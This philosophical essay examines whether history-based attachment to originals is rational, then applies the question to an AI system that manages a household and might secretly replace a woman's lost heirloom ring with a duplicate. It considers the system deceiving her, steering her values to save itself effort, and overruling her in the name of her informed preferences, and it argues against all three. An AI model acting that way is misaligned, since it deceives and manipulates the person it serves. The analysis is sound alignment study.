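Matthes's *Engaging with the Past* questions the common assumption that anything valued for its history must be irreplaceable. His article *History, Value, and Irreplaceability* (2013) argues that some historic things are irreplaceable but that this isn't what makes them valuable. They connect people with the past, and sometimes another object can do that equally well.

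In a similar example from Nebel, someone loses one of Diana's dresses while acquiring another that is valuable in the same way. Nebel doubts that this person has much special reason for regret. Or suppose the woman kept six matching glasses from the table at her wedding. She might care a great deal that they were there but not mind which one breaks.

This limits the argument from history, but it doesn't make the copying machine's duplicates acceptable substitutes. The glasses can replace one another because they were all at the wedding, and a perfect duplicate wasn't.

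However, a duplicate can acquire a past of its own. Thomas discusses a replica of the Ark of the Covenant in Aksum, Ethiopia, which is still a replica but has become a genuine object of veneration through long use in religious ceremonies. If the woman wears a secretly swapped ring for forty years, it too will have been on her hand when her children were born. When she learns of the swap, she could reasonably want both to get her wedding ring back and to keep the duplicate.

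### The experience machine

The woman who never discovers the swap has the same experiences she would have had with the original. Robert Nozick's experience machine is the standard argument that people want more than that. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could stimulate a person's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while she was floating in a tank without knowing it. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and not just feel as though they are doing them. If that is reasonable, it can also be reasonable to want the ring from the wedding and not just the feeling of having it.

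Felipe De Brigard tested whether people refuse to enter an experience machine because they value reality or because they don't want to give up the life they know. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he asked students to imagine learning that they were already in one, and to say whether they would leave. When he said nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay. The share was 50 per cent when he said they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and 87 per cent when he said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail.

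If contact with reality outweighed everything else, nearly everyone should have left. Hardly anyone offered a pleasant life in Monaco should have stayed if they cared only about the quality of their experience. The groups were small, but the results suggest that some of the resistance to Nozick's machine comes from attachment to a familiar life. About half of the students would still have left without any promise that life outside was better, so the results don't show that reality counts for nothing.

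Nebel's defence of status quo bias is an awkward fit for someone already in the experience machine. If she stays because she loves her friends, she is trying to keep valuable things that exist, but the friends in the machine aren't real. She is like a woman who fights to keep a ring because she wrongly believes it is the one from her wedding. The experience machine is therefore weaker support for the preference for the original ring than it first appears. People may well care about having the real thing, but their refusal to plug in is a poor measure of how much they care.

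### How much the argument from history defends

The argument supports preferences based on an object's actual history, but not the belief that something of Kennedy passed into his sweater and is still there. A collector can reasonably care that Lincoln held a particular pen, but sterilising the pen wouldn't change that fact. A collector who thinks cleaning the pen removed its connection with Lincoln needs some other justification.

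Accurate beliefs about a thing's past aren't always enough to justify the reaction either. Someone who refuses to touch a laundered shirt because a person with HIV once wore it may be right about who wore it, but the wearer's illness is no reason to shun a clean shirt. So anyone defending the preference also has to say which pasts justify which responses. That is easy for a wedding, but there may be no general rule for other cases.

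The argument also doesn't settle how much history should count against other goods. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* says Cohen's bias is not absolute, and *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007) quotes him declining to say how far people should honour it when it conflicts with other truths. If the woman could sell her original ring to pay for a stranger's operation and keep the duplicate, she would have a reason to keep the original but, most people would think, a much better reason to sell it. If the money would only buy a slightly nicer sofa, she could reasonably keep the original.

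## What an AI system should take these values to refer to

A woman wears her grandmother's ring, and she has asked the AI system that runs her house to look after the things she cares about. One night a household robot knocks the ring down a drain. The system can take the pipes apart and get it out, or it can make a perfect duplicate from a scan, put that on her bedside table and say nothing. Making the duplicate is less trouble, and she would never find out.

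The system can't do what she asked until it has some idea of what she values about the ring. If she values how it looks on her hand, the duplicate will do. But if she values it because her grandmother wore it, the system has left the ring she asked it to protect in a drain. She may also believe that something of her grandmother is still in the gold, in which case it is not obvious what protecting the thing she values would involve.

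### Values about things nobody observes

In AI safety research, John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) discusses this problem in a general form. It argues that human values are about latent variables, which are quantities that a person infers and never directly observes. The woman infers from the light reaching her eyes that there is a ring on the table and that her grandmother wore it, but she cares about the ring and her grandmother, not the light. She also wants the ring to actually be her grandmother's, not just to believe that it is.

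Wentworth's opening example shows how a system can get this wrong. An AI shows somebody pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank them. A genocide is taking place in one of the worlds, but nothing in the pictures draws attention to it, so she ranks that world as highly as the others. If she does notice mass graves in a news picture and ranks that world low, the AI may learn only that she prefers genocides to stay out of the news. The same procedure fails with the ring because a photograph of the bedside table looks the same whichever ring is on it. She would rank the two mornings equally, and the system would conclude that she doesn't mind the swap.

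Some latent variables correspond to something in the world. Wentworth thinks that even an alien with a very different picture of the world could recognise the pattern people call a tree, because examining one tree gives information about others. But other latent variables correspond to nothing. His example is a person who wants ghosts to actually be happy, not just seem happy to her. An AI that tries to help her using her picture of the world will make false predictions, but if it uses its own, it may find nothing that her value refers to.

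Wentworth does not discuss heirlooms, but valuing a ring can involve both sorts of variable. "The trace of my grandmother in the gold" is like the ghost. "The ring my grandmother wore" is like "tree", because an AI that models physics in an unfamiliar way could still follow the ring's path through space and time back to the grandmother's hand.

### Learning that there are no ghosts

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Abram Demski (2021) raises the objection that the ghost example may not be a problem, because if there are no ghosts, none of them are unhappy and the AI can work on something else. He changes the example to meet this objection. Suppose you and nearly everyone you know try to keep the ghosts of your ancestors happy, and this is how you explain why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. Then you learn that there are no ghosts. Demski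 describes three ways you might react. The last column of the table applies them to a case he does not consider, an owner who learns that no trace of her grandmother is in the ring.

| Reaction | After learning there are no ghosts | After learning there is no trace in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the explanation and keep the values | Lying is still bad | She still wants this ring |
| Drop every value that the belief explained | Beauty and dancing still matter, but truth and family matter much less | She would be happy with either ring |
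| Keep some and drop others | Keep what you would have valued anyway, and drop what the belief had distorted | She still wants this ring, but no longer minds having it cleaned |

Predicting her reaction may not be enough to tell an AI what she values. Demski sees no difficulty for an AI that understands how a person's values would change with the news, provided that the person would trust the change. But some people may not trust it. Someone whose whole morality rested on ghosts might expect to believe *something* afterwards without expecting it to be right, and Demski thinks such a person needs philosophical help. The woman's case is less extreme, but her first reaction could still mislead the AI. She might say in her disappointment that it's only a bit of metal, and a year later wish she had kept it.

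In another way, her case is easier than the ghost case. If the ghosts don't exist, there is nothing that could be happy or sad. But her grandmother wore the ring whether or not anything rubbed off on it, so the woman can fall back on a true belief very close to the false one. She might move from one to the other without noticing that her reason had changed.

This bears on whether a person can value something she misdescribes. On Putnam's account of Twin Earth, people in 1750 could talk about H2O without knowing any chemistry, even if they thought water was an element. Perhaps the woman's phrase "what makes this ring special" similarly refers to whatever really connects the ring with her grandmother. If so, she valued the ring's history all along but misdescribed it. But she may have meant only the trace, in which case her words refer to nothing. Her reaction to the news is some evidence of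 which she meant, though she could also have changed her mind.

### Translating a goal into a new picture of the world

The same difficulty can arise inside a single agent. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world, and its goal may be defined in terms of them. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) calls it an "ontological crisis" when the agent adopts a better model in which that goal is no longer well defined. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model without atoms, it can no longer tell which states to aim for.

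One could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, since that does not change with the model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and its perceptions are only a proxy for that. (An agent that wanted only the *sight* of the ring on the table would make the duplicate.)

De Blanc proposes that the agent score a state in its new model by translating it into the old model and looking up the old score. A program searches for the translation that makes each model as good as possible at predicting what the other predicts. He tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The corridor has four positions in the agent's old model and five in its new one. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end with the same end in the old model, and treated the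 new centre position as a roughly even mixture of the two old middle positions. The agent therefore still goes to the right-hand end, as it should. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models.

It is still a helpful way to think about the ring. In the woman's old picture, "contains something of my grandmother" was true of the ring and false of any duplicate, because only the ring had been on her grandmother's hand. In a more accurate picture, "my grandmother wore it" is also true of the ring and false of any duplicate, so translating to the closest match would replace the trace with the history. This translation is doubtful in other cases. Somebody who believes in a trace may think that sterilising the ring removes it, or that it leaves with the old gold during a repair, though neither would change who wore the ring. But a system only deciding whether to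 swap the rings doesn't have to settle those cases, because the woman loses something on either description.

A translation can also fail completely. In an example from later discussion of de Blanc's paper, a robot collects spare change around a house until a prankster replaces its model of the world with particle physics. The new model contains no coins, so the robot crashes. Continuing with a bad translation could have been worse, because the robot might have collected anything. People don't react like this when they learn that coins consist of particles. Coins are real even though they aren't basic ingredients of physics, whereas the trace in the ring doesn't exist at any level of description. A system that confused these two cases might decide that rings and grandmothers don't matter either.

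### Four readings of "she values this ring"

The system could interpret what the woman values in at least four ways. The table shows what it would do under each interpretation if it could swap the rings without her noticing. The comparison applies the ideas above to the ring, and neither Wentworth nor Demski proposes it.

| What she values | What the system does |
|---|---|
| The ring's appearance and function | Makes the duplicate |
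| An essence, as she imagines it | Gets the original out if it reasons from her beliefs; sees no reason to if it reasons from its own |
| The ring's actual history | Gets the original out |
| Whatever she would want if fully informed | Does what it predicts she would then choose |

Which of these is right depends on the owner. For *Deco*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine adults about objects they had been attached to for at least six months, mostly soft toys, before designing AI companions based on such objects. Five were attached to the particular object and what they had been through with it. One had a toy seal that had travelled with him through internships in several countries, and another had a stuffed dog that her partner had made in memory of her dead miniature pinscher. A sixth would have accepted a substitute for her toy aubergine as long as it had the same physical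 form. For the other three, the object stood for a story or a relationship. One had bought a Pokémon toy with his partner, and another had a keychain from a friend, a miniature replica of a famous bronze horse.

Interviews with nine people from university communities can't show how common each kind of attachment is, and the researchers didn't offer anyone a perfect duplicate. But the interviews are a good reason to doubt that a system could apply one rule to every treasured object.

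The appearance reading suits the owner of the aubergine. But if a system applied it to the seal, the reading would let it replace everything the seal's owner treasured, one object at a time, while he still felt that nothing had changed. A system could easily come to use this reading, because appearance and function are the easiest things to measure and owners don't complain about swaps they haven't noticed.

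The essence reading has the problem Wentworth describes. If the system adopts the woman's beliefs, it will refuse to have the ring cleaned in case the trace comes off, and a fraud could persuade it to guard a brooch instead by claiming to have moved the trace there. If the system relies on its own beliefs, it will think neither ring contains a trace and may conclude that she has nothing to lose. This repeats the debunking argument, which fails if she would still want the ring after giving up the belief.

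The history reading avoids both mistakes. An object's history is real, and philosophers have defended it as a source of final value. But every object has a history, and a system that protected all of them could never throw anything away. It still has to find out which histories the woman cares about. The system could also give the past too much weight. Suppose it discovers that a jeweller switched the rings twenty years ago and that the grandmother's real one is in a shop across town. On a strict history reading, the system should quietly switch them back. But the woman has worn the other ring for twenty years and might be horrified to lose it.

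The system could take the value to be whatever she would want if fully informed. In principle this handles all these cases, since an informed woman could take the fraud, the jeweller and the paper clips into account, but nobody can observe what she would want. One of the proposals Demski lists for defining improved human values appeals to what people would think if they were somewhat smarter, knew more and had grown up longer together. It is hard to say what such a person would think about a ring, and her answer might depend on the order in which she learned things or on who explained them. This reading also gives the system an excuse to overrule her, because whenever she objects, it can say that she would agree if she knew what it knows.

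Demski suggests a useful restriction. He thinks an AI should pursue people's values using models that, by those people's own standards, track the things they care about. He compares this to trusting a brilliant psychiatrist to judge better than you can how depressed someone is. The AI's estimate should track the truth rather than agree with yours, because an AI that aimed at agreement could get it by fooling you. Under this restriction, the woman could let the system tell her which ring is which, and even correct her about the trace, because by her own standards it is better at finding out. The system could not decide that she never cared which ring she had.

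### Whether to swap the rings

The system will usually be unsure which reading is right, so it has to act on a guess. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that making the duplicate saves 10 units of effort, and that leaving the original in the drain costs the woman 50 units if its history matters to her. Let *q* be the system's credence that it does, meaning how likely the system thinks this is on a scale from 0 to 1. The system saves the 10 either way and loses the 50 with probability *q*, so the expected value of the swap is

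10 − 50*q*.

This is positive only when *q* is below 0.2. If the system puts the chance that the history matters at one in ten, it would expect the swap to gain 5 units. At even odds, it would expect to lose 15. So even a system that is 70 per cent confident the woman doesn't care about history has good reason to take the pipes apart. Five of the nine owners in the *Deco* interviews were attached to the particular object. If the system used that proportion as a rough starting credence, it would expect the swap to lose almost 18 units.

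The system can usually do better by asking her, whether it wakes her up or waits until morning. Suppose that asking lowers the value of the outcome by 1 unit and she answers correctly. The system then makes the duplicate only if she doesn't mind, so the expected value of asking is 10(1 − *q*) − 1, or 9 − 10*q*.

| Credence that history matters | Swap without asking | Recover the original without asking | Ask first |
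|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.95 | 0 | 8.99 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.3 | −5 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | −15 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.95 | −37.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

With these figures, asking is best whenever *q* is between 0.025 and 0.9, because a mistake does much more harm than a question. Asking wastes time only when the system is already nearly certain, as it should be about most paper clips at one end and perhaps about a ring she has cried over at the other.

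The calculation leaves out the fact that the ring is hers. Most people would object to a system that secretly replaced their property, even if they didn't care about its history. If we subtract another 10 units for this wrong, the swap is worth −50*q*, which is never positive. Even someone who thinks that only experiences matter should worry about a system that makes secret swaps, because once people know about them, every owner has to wonder which of her things have been replaced.

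Asking can fail in several ways, the simplest being that she may give the wrong answer. Suppose the odds are even that history matters to her, and that if it does, there is one chance in five that the system concludes it doesn't. The expected value of asking then falls from 4 to 0, and the system would do just as well to go straight to the pipes. Such mistakes are quite likely if the question is badly worded. "Would you like your ring back on the table by morning?" and "Shall I leave your grandmother's ring in the drain and give you a copy?" describe the same plan, but she might say yes to the first and no to the second. People's answers about duplicated persons depended just as heavily on how the researchers told the story.

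She may also not understand what she is agreeing to. Wentworth considers having an AI ask people to rank its possible actions, but objects that people can't foresee all the effects and that some actions may not fit their picture of the world. A premodern thinker, for example, could not have ranked plans for genetic engineering. The woman knows what a copy is, but every copy she has seen was a bit worse than the original, so she may have an imperfect copy in mind when she answers.

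Her answer may also depend on a false belief. If she says she wants the original because her grandmother is in it, the system could respect that answer, or first tell her that there is no trace of her grandmother in it. Telling her seems more honest, but if she then stops caring, the system avoids the work of retrieving the original. Demski worries about a general version of this problem, in which an AI that is supposed to satisfy people's values finds it easier to change them. The system could follow the same facts with "so it's just metal" or "but she did wear it for forty years", and it can predict which is likely to spare it the work. A sensible precaution would be to separate explaining the facts from retrieving the original, so that whatever does the explaining gains nothing from her choice. The original is safe enough in the drain for a day or two, so the system could also give her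 time to think.

Finally, the person may be unable to tell the system what she values. A grandmother may no longer be able to say whether she would have minded a replacement, and a small child can't say much about a blanket. The system should then keep as many options open as it can, which nearly always means keeping the original, because it can make a duplicate later but may not be able to get the original back.

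### Whether she has a bias or a value

A system might hope to avoid asking by watching what the woman does. It could notice that she always takes the original when she has a choice. But this doesn't show whether she values the original or is making a mistake, because several explanations predict the same choices:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| The ring her grandmother wore | She picks what she wants | Turns down the duplicate |
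| Any ring that looks like this one | An irrational fear of copies gets in the way | Turns down the duplicate |
| To be rid of the original | She always picks the opposite of what she wants | Turns down the duplicate |

The last explanation is absurd, but nothing in her behaviour rules it out. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann published a general result of this kind in 2018. As Demski summarises Armstrong's argument, too many sets of values are always consistent with the data, and a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. A learner with that preference can still easily end up with exactly the wrong values, as in the table's last row, because "wants the opposite and picks the opposite" is hardly longer than "wants it and picks it".

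Assuming she is rational would rule out the last two rows, but it would also count every real bias as a value. Demski points out that even for a rational person, the theorems that recover values from choices need far more choices than anyone could make. One of them, by the statistician Leonard Savage, requires preferences between all possible ways of assigning outcomes to states of the world, including nonsensical ones. For example, the choice between a ring and its atom-for-atom duplicate matters for the theory, but nobody has ever faced it.

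People nonetheless work out what their friends want all the time. Armstrong concludes that they must rely on some prior knowledge, and that an AI would need to get that knowledge from people. It would help to assume that a preference counts as a value if the person keeps it after losing any false beliefs behind it and wouldn't choose to be rid of it. Under that assumption, some of the experiments on originals provide the information that behaviour alone doesn't.

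The informed-preference test is the most direct, since it would show how much of the preference remains once people stop believing in a trace, and whether they wish they could stop caring. The experiment with pens from the same batch, one of which had belonged to a famous person, would address the second row of the table, because participants would have satisfied themselves that the substitute was just as good. No one has reported running either experiment. The sterilised-sweater experiment has been run, and it suggests that touch accounts for part of what people pay for an admired celebrity's clothes, probably a small part. This hints that correcting a belief about traces would leave much of the preference in place, although the bids were for strangers' sweaters and not for a grandmother's ring.

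The argument depends heavily on that assumption, however. Someone who thinks all sentimental attachment is an error could say that the preference that remains after the test is a stubborn bias, and no further experiment would refute him. But he would have to explain what standard the woman is failing to meet, if it is neither the truth nor anything she wants. Experiments also produce averages, which a system could use to set *q* before it knows anything about an owner. It should move a long way from that figure once it has met her.

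### What language models do with originals and kinds

A household system of this kind would probably run on a large language model, which learns from human writing, so it may have picked up human attitudes to originals before anyone tells it what a particular owner wants. The obvious test would be to give such models the copying-machine stories and compare their answers with people's. No study from 2025 or 2026 that does this has come to light, though one may well exist. The published work is about kinds, or about labels that identify who made something.

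In *You are what you're for*, Zhang, She and colleagues gave two early language models, GPT-3 and BLOOM, the stories from classic experiments on essentialism and asked each question 50 times. On Keil's stories about surgery, GPT-3 gave the majority human answer 49 per cent of the time, and BLOOM 42 per cent. On one set of Gelman and Wellman's questions, GPT-3 gave it only 19 per cent of the time. The models matched people's answers more often when a story mentioned what a thing was for.

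The researchers wrote new stories. In one, scientists try to turn a chicken into a worm. The result still looks like a chicken, but it no longer produces eggs and only helps decompose organic matter. A change of purpose made a later version of GPT-3 about 80 percentage points more likely to call the result a new thing, while a change of appearance made it only about 11 points more likely. In further experiments, purpose mattered most, followed by what the thing was made of, and then appearance. The researchers suggest that language alone may be enough to produce essentialist beliefs.

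A system that identified things by their purpose would be poorly suited to looking after heirlooms, because it could not distinguish an original ring from a duplicate that serves every purpose the original does. But the models were sorting things into kinds, and a system could classify both objects as rings without treating them as the same ring. The models are also very old by the standards of the field.

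Later models came closer to human judgements about kinds. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) tested how readily GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would extend an unfamiliar property from one kind to another, such as from cats to lions. GPT-4 mostly matched people. The main exception was that people sometimes find an argument weaker when a premise is added, and GPT-4 didn't reproduce this.

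Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, examined something closer to essentialism. People agree that aeroplanes have wings and, less strongly, that they have passengers. When asked whether aeroplanes have these things *because they are aeroplanes*, people agree slightly less for wings (2.6, down from 2.9 on a scale from −3 to 3) and much less for passengers (0.6, down from 1.8). The researchers compared people's ratings of 208 such statements with the results from eight language models. The older models mainly responded to how common a property was. GPT-3.5 barely made the further distinction, but GPT-4, the newest model tested, made it clearly. This shows that a model can learn from text alone that some properties belong to a kind more deeply than others, which some psychologists had thought impossible.

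*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) examines whether the factors that explain people's judgements about generic statements also explain those of language models. For example, people accept "Lions have manes" but not "Lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. One of the paper's methods is to shift the models' internal states and see whether their answers change as predicted.

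None of this concerns individuals. The nearest evidence about origins is Haverals's experiment, in which language models favoured literary passages labelled as human-written even more strongly than people did. The pattern was similar when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" without naming the writer Queneau, so his fame doesn't explain it. In a second study, 14 models judged passages by one another and by Queneau, and they marked down passages labelled as AI-written, no matter which model had written them.

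These models' preference for human authors doesn't imply that they would also prefer the original ring. That preference is for one kind of maker, and the granddaughter's reason for wanting her grandmother's ring isn't the jeweller who made it.

A better study would use new stories, because the old experiments are probably in current models' training data and the models could repeat the published results. It would ask a model which ring the owner should get back and, separately, what most people would say. It would then put the model in charge of a simulated house where the ring is in the drain, a duplicate is easier to provide and the owner is asleep, since a model that answers a questionnaire correctly might still choose the easier option when it has to act. The simulated owners should also differ. If one cares only about the shape of her toy aubergine and another wants the actual seal he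 travelled with, a model that gives both the average human answer will be wrong about at least one.
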